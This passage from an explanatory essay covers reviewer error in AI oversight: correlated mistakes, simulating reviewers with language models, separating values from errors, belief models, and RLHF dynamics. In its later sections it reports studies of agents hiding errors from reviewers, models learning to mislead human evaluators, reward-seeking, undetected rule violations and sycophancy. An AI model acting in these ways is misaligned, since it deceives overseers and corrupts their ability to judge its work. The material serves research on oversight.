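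Statisticians usually reduce this burden with a hierarchical model, in which the estimate for each reviewer starts at the average for similar reviewers and moves away from it only as evidence about that reviewer accumulates. A prediction about a new reviewer is therefore mostly a prediction about the group.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The methods that use only votes assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent once we know an item's right answer and perhaps its difficulty. If three reviewers are each wrong on 20% of items and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of items.

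Now suppose a tenth of the items fool each reviewer 90% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 20%, the error rate on the other items has to be 12.2%. All three are then wrong on

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.122³ = 7.5% of items

The reviewers are no less accurate individually, but they are unanimously wrong more than nine times as often. The damage is worse for a developer who estimates accuracy from agreement:

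| | Independent mistakes | A tenth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's true error rate | 20% | 20% |
| How often two reviewers agree | 68% | 79% |
| Error rate estimated from agreement | 20% | 12% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 11% |

The shared mistakes increase agreement, which makes the reviewers look more accurate than they are. If the developer estimated an error rate of 12%, they would expect about one unanimous verdict in 400 to be wrong, but the true figure is about one in nine.

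If the developer created gold labels by thoroughly checking 100 unanimous verdicts, it would find about 11 wrong. The developer would then know that the independence assumption had failed, but not which of the unchecked verdicts were wrong.

The classic evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes comes from software. Some engineers had proposed that several teams write the same critical program and that the programs' outputs be combined by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

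Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one was expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

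About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Several programmers, for instance, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities, so they can't be due to a common teacher. The most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a program with several shared faults.

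Programs with the same fault sometimes failed on different cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Similarly, two reviewers with the same wrong rule may make their mistakes on different items.

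Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off faults more easily than common ones. If so, something similar could happen in AI review. When automatic tests and a first reviewer have removed the careless errors, the remaining ones may be those that most people would miss, and a second reviewer would catch fewer of them than we would expect from that reviewer's accuracy.

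Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and some of them misdescribed it, according to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper acknowledges that the experiment had limits. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and they solved only one problem. Writing a program is also different from judging one. But code reviewers have to consider the same boundary cases as programmers, so it would be surprising if their oversights were independent.

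### Simulating a person with a language model

A language model can read the item itself, so it might not need a list of features. If it could imitate a reviewer well enough, a developer could run it on new items to see where the reviewer would probably make mistakes. Researchers have already done something like this for chess players, but with a network built only for chess.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the best-known attempt at a general model. Centaur is Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, trained further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data cover about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices, many of them in gambling, learning and memory tasks. Centaur is trained to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that person has done so far.

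Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. For people left out of its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialized models that psychologists had built for each task. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It also did better than those models when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option.

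The test closest to AI review used logic questions from an American law school admission exam, a type of problem missing from the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 and the original Llama 1.92 (lower is better), so the extra training helped. But those scores correspond to probabilities of only 19% and 15%. Questions on this exam normally have five options. If the study kept all five, assigning 20% to each would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

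### What Centaur's critics found

Much of Centaur's success seems to come from patterns in people's earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialized models on all four tasks tested when researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". On two of them, it did so even when the only input was the list of past choices. It did better with the proper instructions, so it wasn't ignoring them completely. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur did worse than specialized models on some tasks once researchers removed the choice history.

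A good model should use people's habits, but habits are little help in finding errors. Like a chess model that always predicts the most likely move, a model that has learned only that a reviewer usually approves changes can match most verdicts without identifying any false approvals.

Using a person's real history also makes the task easier than simulating the person from scratch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the two swap after 50 turns. Given the player's real choices, a model that always expects the player to repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. If the model has to play the game alone, it will keep choosing the machine it started with, even after the swap.

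Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than the original Llama did, but it adapted less when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched machines. (The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people.) Binz and colleagues had reported that when Centaur played another slot-machine game alone, it earned a similar average reward to people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce how people's choices in that game changed with the number of turns left.

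Their third test focused on errors. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur hadn't trained on this test, and it made both kinds of mistake much more often than people do. A developer who used a simulator like this to estimate how often reviewers will miss something could get a figure far too high.

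Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a path toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behavior is evidence of a similar mechanism. This objection matters less if the aim is only to find likely mistakes. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful without modeling how they fold. But a model that relies on shortcuts may fail without warning when the items being judged change, as they do for reviewers with every new AI system.

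### Asking a model where people will be wrong

A developer could also skip the imitation and ask a language model what mistakes people will make. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, tried this with forecasts. They used 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, and forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments from the TESS project. GPT-5 made the predictions for ForecastBench, and the smaller GPT-5-mini made them for TESS.

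In the most direct test, the model was given a summary of the human forecasts, estimated how far off they were likely to be, and moved its own forecast in the direction that should correct them. If it could predict the direction of human error, its errors should have become less like people's. For comparison, another prompt told the model to give an unreasonable answer in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

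| | Correlation with human errors | Model's mean squared error | Human mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.514 |
| ForecastBench, correcting human errors | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | 0.514 |
| TESS, ordinary forecast | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.0104 |
| TESS, correcting human errors | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.0104 |
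| TESS, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.0104 |

On ForecastBench, the correction attempt made the model's errors almost identical to people's, perhaps because the model moved toward the human forecasts it had just seen. On TESS, the correlation fell a little and the forecasts improved, but they remained much less accurate than the human ones. Some of that improvement may have come just from the model seeing better forecasts.

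The ForecastBench figures are strange enough to warrant caution. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question requires no knowledge and would give a squared error of 0.25, yet the human forecasts had an error of 0.514. That is hard to believe of expert forecasters, and it may point to a problem with how the researchers selected or scored the questions. Such a problem would also explain why a deliberately unreasonable forecast did so well.

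Errors can be highly correlated even when people and the model haven't made the same mistake. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, although neither has done anything wrong. Forecast errors always include some of this shared chance, unlike errors in judging whether a program works. Scoring a model's guess about the direction of each human error would better test whether it can predict those errors. In their main results, Byun and Wilder score the final forecasts instead.

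Byun and Wilder also tested whether the relationship between human and AI forecasts carries over to new topics. They fitted a formula for combining the two kinds of forecast on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. For experiments on how an issue is framed, this worked about as well as fitting the formula on that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as large. On a group of ForecastBench questions about prices, the formula from other topics did better. They conclude that changes in the relationship between topics are hard to anticipate.

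None of these results shows that a simulated reviewer can predict which new items a real reviewer will get wrong. Centaur's scores measure how well it predicts right and wrong choices together, and its one result on exam-style reasoning was weak. GPT-5 had little success correcting human forecasts, though newer models may do better. Some models have found likely errors on new items, such as the networks for chess blunders and disputed eye images. They learned from many human judgments of the same kind of item and did not have to imitate a whole person.

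## Telling a reviewer's errors apart from the reviewer's values

Suppose an annotator always picks the longer of two answers. They may like detail, or they may want accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. Either way, a reward model fitted to their choices will favor long answers. The developer wants to keep the annotator's preferences and correct their mistakes, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

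### Any values can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any values, some planner would produce that behavior in a person with those values, even if only by ignoring the values.

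Here are four explanations of the annotator who always picks the longer answer:

| What the annotator values | How they choose | What an AI should write for them |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Perfectly | Long answers |
| Accurate answers | They mistake length for accuracy | Accurate answers |
| Short answers | They always pick the answer they like less | Short answers |
| Nothing in particular | They pick the longer answer out of habit | Anything |

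All four predict the same choice on every pair, so collecting more choices can't show which one is right. The problem remains even under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption that the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation when several fit equally well, though scientists often use it to choose in such cases. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner together.

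A person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. The second description is only a couple of minus signs longer, so preferring the simpler description does little to rule it out. Dawid and Skene's method has the same ambiguity, because votes alone can't show whether reviewers are usually right or usually wrong.

The other reason is that a preference for simple explanations would favor the view that people never make mistakes. "This person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly" adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

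Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, given a reasonable programming language, the unrealistic explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They argued, but did not prove, that the realistic explanation is more complex. Even if they are wrong about that, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from the opposite values.

### Assumptions that separate values from errors

People regularly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. A developer also needs such assumptions to tell a reviewer's errors apart from the reviewer's values.

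To separate a reviewer's errors from their values, we could assume that people mostly act in their own interests. The choice formula behind RLHF does this by taking the reliability β to be positive, which rules out an annotator who always picks the answer they like less. But this assumption doesn't help us decide whether an annotator who picks longer answers likes length or mistakes it for accuracy.

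With gold labels, a developer can make a stronger assumption, such as that people checking medical facts want the true answer. Any departure from the gold label then counts as an error. The developer can measure errors on the items with gold labels and use them to interpret judgments on the rest. This also assumes that people make the same kinds of errors on both sets, which is doubtful if the items without gold labels are the hard ones.

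It can also help to know how someone reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confident play, that he is ahead. Both explanations fit the call, but knowing whether she had been studying the cards or Bob would make it easier to tell what she wants.

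### Learning the errors from data

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from what they do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the model of a person more realistic, either adding known biases by hand or learning them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

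The simulated people moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Half of the simulated people also made random errors. An algorithm inferred the value of each square from the people's movements. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the inferred values.

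They gave one version of the algorithm the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, so it could learn how the person planned before inferring the rewards in the other 1,000. This is like having gold labels for some items. Another version had no known rewards. It started by assuming that the person planned perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

| Method | Average share of the available reward earned |
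|---|---|
| Assume that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that people make only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the errors from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn errors and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn errors and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without a starting assumption, the algorithm learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

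Learning the errors did better than assuming the wrong ones, but the algorithm needed a neural network that could only approximate planning. For simulated people who planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

The grid may also have been too easy a test of systematic errors. The exact planner, which assumed that people planned perfectly, scored between 88% and 99% on biased people who made no random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that seeing which square a person ends up on may be enough in this task. The same planner scored as low as 9% on people who also made random errors.

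All the learning methods assumed that a person makes the same kinds of errors in every task, and Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Real reviewers probably use different rules for code and essays.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

Shah and colleagues give an example of how modeling the wrong bias can mislead an AI. A student allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline, because people underestimate how long work takes. An AI whose model of people allows only for short-term temptation might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

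*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong bias harms the inference far more than the bias itself does. A bias we understand can even help the inference. In one example, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so we learn nothing about their preference, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more.

What if the model is nearly right? Suppose a shorter answer is better by 0.2 on the reward scale, but length adds 0.3 to the log-odds that an annotator picks the longer one. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer are then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is a probability of 52.5%. The developer sees the 52.5% and subtracts whatever effect of length they have assumed:

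| Assumed effect of length | Inferred advantage of the shorter answer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 |

The error in the inferred reward is always the same size as the error in the assumed bias. But once the developer underestimates the bias by more than 0.2, the worse answer gets the higher reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. Their main condition is roughly that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead them to prefer vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but the paper also describes a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

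Without that condition, they could construct cases in which an almost perfect model of the person leads to wildly wrong inferences about the person's values. These cases required changing the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, so they think such cases are unlikely in practice. In their experiments with simulated biases and with real people's play in a video game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward.

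Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They found that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward, as the distance between two sets of numbers. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for honesty is very close to a reward of −0.01, but only an AI that maximized the first would be honest.

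This objection is serious because a developer cares about what the AI will do with the reward. But Skalse and Abate ask when a model is guaranteed to be safe for every set of values a person might have. A model can fail that test and still work for most people, so we can't tell from their results how often a slightly wrong model would cause trouble.

### When reviewers see only part of what happened

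A belief model describes what a reviewer thinks an AI did. Building one is a narrower task than modeling all of a reviewer's errors, and it covers a common kind of mistake, in which the reviewer wants the right thing but is wrong about what happened.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reviewers who see only part of an AI's work. In its main example, an agent has to install software and the reviewer sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the software, the installation may have failed or the agent may never have tried.

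In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer values a working installation at 5, a failure with a visible error at −4, a hidden failure at −5 and no attempt at 0. Installation works half the time. If the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank log hides a failure, they will rate the log 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the agent does | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
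| Tries, and hides any errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0 |
| Doesn't try | −1 | 0 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide its errors. Showing them earns higher ratings only if the reviewer thinks that more than 80% of blank logs hide a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the AI gets higher ratings while the reviewer overestimates its work by more. Reviewers who are too suspicious cause overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to avoid looking bad. For example, it might fill the log with details the reviewer would rather not read, to prove that it did the job. Lang and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, if ordinary RLHF leads to suboptimal behavior, that behavior must involve at least one of these two problems.

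Lang and colleagues then tested whether a belief model would help, using simulated reviewers whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of the four test cases. A version that used the belief model found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the case where it failed, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. They are therefore consistent with a reviewer who especially likes successful installations by an agent that would have hidden errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for whatever the feedback leaves undetermined.

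### Crediting praise to what the reviewer believed

The 2024 analysis requires the reviewer's probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use features instead, meaning general properties of the AI's behavior that the reviewer cares about. The reviewer's feedback is then a sum over the features:

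rating = b<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …

Here b<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the reviewer believes that feature *i* is present, and v<sub>i</sub> is how much they value it. The true value of the behavior is the same sum with the actual strength of each feature in place of the believed strength.

Lang and Forré's example is a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was gripping it, and people gave it positive feedback.

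Suppose a reviewer values a grip at 10 and a hand in front of the ball at 0, and rates two videos:

| What the hand does | Belief that it is gripping | Belief that it is only in front | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the ball | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Stays in front of the ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |

Without a belief model, the developer attributes each rating to what the hand actually did, so gripping the ball gets a value of 10 and staying in front of it gets 8. If attempts to grip succeed only half the time and a failed attempt is worth nothing, trying to grip earns an average of 5. The robot will therefore learn to hold its hand in front of the ball.

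With the belief model, the developer credits the ratings to what the reviewer thought the hand did:

- first video: v<sub>grip</sub> = 10
- second video: 0.8 × v<sub>grip</sub> + 0.2 × v<sub>front</sub> = 8, so v<sub>front</sub> = 0

Trying to grip is now worth 5 and staying in front is worth nothing, which is what the reviewer wanted all along.

The result can depend heavily on how accurately the developer estimates the reviewer's beliefs. If the developer thinks the reviewer was only 60% convinced by the second video, the equation becomes 6 + 0.4 × v<sub>front</sub> = 8. Staying in front then gets a value of 5, the same as trying to grip. If the developer's estimate is 90%, the value is −10.

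Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that small errors in a belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. But the size of those errors in the inferred values depends on how well the reviewer's beliefs distinguish the features. In this example they distinguish them poorly, because the reviewer thought both videos probably showed a grip.

### What reviewers have to notice

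If the second video had completely fooled the reviewer, the developer would have learned nothing from it about the value of a hand in front of the ball. The developer would have needed another video, perhaps from the side, in which the reviewer could see that the hand wasn't touching the ball.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the reviewer's ratings determine the value of anything the AI might do. This holds whenever the true features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of the features that the reviewer believed were present in the examples.

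A developer can work out what a reviewer values even if the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a code reviewer rates a program 5 because it works, without noticing that it has a security hole. If the reviewer never notices a hole in any program, the developer can't tell from the ratings how the reviewer values security holes, or even whether the value is negative. But if the reviewer notices a hole in another working program and rates that program −3, the developer can calculate that the reviewer values a hole at −3 − 5 = −8. The first program is therefore worth 5 − 8 = −3 by the reviewer's standards.

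The belief model corrected a false approval, but only because the developer knew that the first program had a hole and that the reviewer had missed it. The reviewer reported neither fact, so a flaw that nobody can detect remains a problem.

Prior knowledge about values can sometimes replace an example. Lang and Forré imagine a case where we can infer what a child likes in stories without any ratings of scary ones, because we know that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

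### Building a belief model without knowing the reviewer's concepts

Nobody has a list of the features a reviewer thinks in, so Lang and Forré asked when a developer can use a model with different features. One belief model covers another if, for any values a person might have, it can produce both the same ratings and the same true values as the other. If a model covers the reviewer's real one and is complete, the developer can recover the right values from it without knowing the reviewer's concepts.

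For example, a reviewer might consider only whether a program is "dangerous", while the developer's model separates leaking passwords from deleting files. The developer's model can still represent the reviewer's by giving both features the same value, as long as it correctly describes what the reviewer notices. But it needs more data, because it requires examples of both leaks and deletions, whereas one rating of a program the reviewer sees as dangerous would be enough to determine the value of danger.

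Covering lets the developer use different concepts, but the model must still match the ratings exactly. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theory to future work.

They suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in such a model's internal activity, so the activity might serve as the list of features. The procedure would be:

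1. Give one version of the model what the reviewer saw, and treat its internal activity as the reviewer's beliefs.
2. Find the weights that best predict the reviewer's ratings from that activity.
3. Give another version the full record of what the AI did, and apply the same weights to its activity to get the true value.

The hard part is making the first version match the reviewer's beliefs. If the reviewer only lacks information, developers can use the same model for both steps and withhold that information in the first. They would make a small change to ordinary RLHF by training the reward model on what the reviewer saw instead of the full record.

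For cases where the reviewer saw everything but didn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They acknowledge that a prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity, much as the chess network Maia-2 still registered threats when it imitated novices. An earlier version might also have different blind spots from a person's.

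Lang and Forré prove theorems and work through small invented examples, but they don't test the method on real reviewers or train an AI with it. They propose starting with simulated reviewers whose beliefs are known, and testing separately whether a foundation model can represent a reviewer's mistaken beliefs.

A developer could also measure some beliefs directly by asking reviewers what they think happened before asking how good it was. With the robot hand, the developer would ask whether it is holding the ball, then compare the answers with the simulator's record to see how often reviewers are wrong.

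## How training moves AI outputs toward reviewers' weak points

Training an AI on reviewers' verdicts can make an earlier measurement of their error rate badly wrong, even if the reviewers judge exactly as before.

### The selection effect

Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of common faults and 60% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of all faults. They then approve 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% of faulty outputs. The rare kind accounts for 6 of those 10.5 points, or 57% of the false approvals. If the faults in the next round follow the mix of those that reviewers approved, 57% of them will be of the rare kind, and the same thing happens again:

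| Round | Rare kind's share of all faults | Faulty outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 57% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 57% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |

The rate levels off at 60% because the reviewers in the example don't miss any kind of fault more often than that. A real AI might also produce new kinds of fault that they miss more often.

This doesn't mean that the AI is getting worse, because the table leaves out its good work. Say that 8,000 of the first 10,000 outputs are sound and that reviewers approve 95% of sound outputs. If each kind of output becomes more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it, we get:

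| Round | Sound outputs | Common faults | Rare faults | Faulty outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 210 |
| 2 | 9,731 | 115 | 154 | 98 |
| 3 | 9,895 | 6 | 99 | 60 |

The number of faulty outputs that get past the reviewers falls by more than two-thirds, although the reviewers miss a growing share of the faults. The developer may underestimate how many get through by continuing to use the old error rate. In round 3, the reviewers reject about 45 faulty outputs and miss about 60. A developer who still thinks they catch 89.5% of faults would conclude that they missed about 5.

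Training on approval does more harm when the AI can't do the task. Every output is then faulty, so the first table describes everything the AI produces, and a developer who sees approval climb from 10.5% to 57% may think the AI is learning. Training on approval also does more harm when reviewers prefer a faulty kind of output to sound work, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did when the weaker document was longer. Faults of that kind will spread even if the AI could have done the job properly.

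Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this reasoning a general form. They show that when training changes how often a model produces each output, the average level of any trait *s* changes by

change = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

Here ω is the output's new frequency divided by its old one, so its average is 1. The right-hand side is the covariance of ω and s. Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. In the first round above, the rare kind (s = 1) becomes 5.71 times as common, so its share of faults rises by 0.1 × 5.71 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.47, from 10% to 57%.

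The trait doesn't have to be one that developers reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being right. The equation closely tracked how the influence of wrong suggestions changed during training. But the calculation uses the model's probabilities after each update, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. Forecasting the change would require knowing in advance how strongly training will favor each output. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

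### An early experiment and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people find a model's mistakes harder to catch after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. No participant knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

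For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because their reviewers relied mostly on a few simple tests.

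| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In Wen and colleagues' study, the rate at which reviewers approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. That is a relative increase of about 60% in both cases, while the models barely became more accurate.

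The count of false approvals includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't have come from the trained model solving the easy questions and leaving the hard ones. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either, since reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540), and between 71% and 90% of them made more errors on the trained model's outputs, depending on the task and reward. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and reviewers mistakenly approved the remaining wrong outputs far less often.

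A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. During training, the software cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how good an argument sounded.

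Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When the newer model was trained with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to have been the main obstacle. Unlike in their rerun of the original setup, though, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose.

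They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test how much that mattered. Wen's team told them the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers can't check long sources either.

Everyone agrees that the reviewers approved more wrong outputs, but there is disagreement about whether normal training would have produced the same result. Both experiments fit the selection calculation. A model that can't see the relevant text can't earn more reward by being right, so training can only select among guesses and the arguments for them. Once the model had the text, correct answers earned more reward. Wen's results are therefore most relevant to tasks that are too hard for the AI or whose results can't be checked when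 reward is assigned.

The rerun also doesn't show how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong would be. The selection calculation suggests that they would be more convincing than the wrong answers the model gave before training, though there were fewer of them. Testing this would require showing the answers to people.

### Selecting for approval and aiming for it

Training can move an AI's outputs toward reviewers' weak points even if the AI has no aim. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favors a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets it selected. But training could also favor trying to score well. An AI that did this might find reviewers' weak points in situations it had never met in training, and a developer couldn't predict those weak points from the faults that training had rewarded.

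There is some evidence of this tendency. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do unintended things to score well on tasks, including playing down problems with their work. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favor breaking a safety rule if doing so earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties for caught violations.

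In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an AI aims for its grader's approval. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions acted more in line with the grader's preferences. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect, so this kind of training doesn't always produce the tendency. In the training studied, both models worked on tasks with checkable answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about models trained on human verdicts.

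### When RLHF makes an AI agree more

Annotators' preference for answers that agree with the user is one of the measured biases that training could amplify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will. They consider users who have said something false, and divide an AI's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. If the AI agrees in a share *p* of its answers before training, then after ideal training of strength *k* it agrees in a share

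p × m<sub>1</sub> / [p × m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × m<sub>0</sub>]

where m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>k × reward</sup> over the agreeing answers and m<sub>0</sub> is the same average over the corrections. Agreement increases exactly when m<sub>1</sub> is greater than m<sub>0</sub>. If training is weak, this condition reduces to whether agreeing answers get a higher reward on average.

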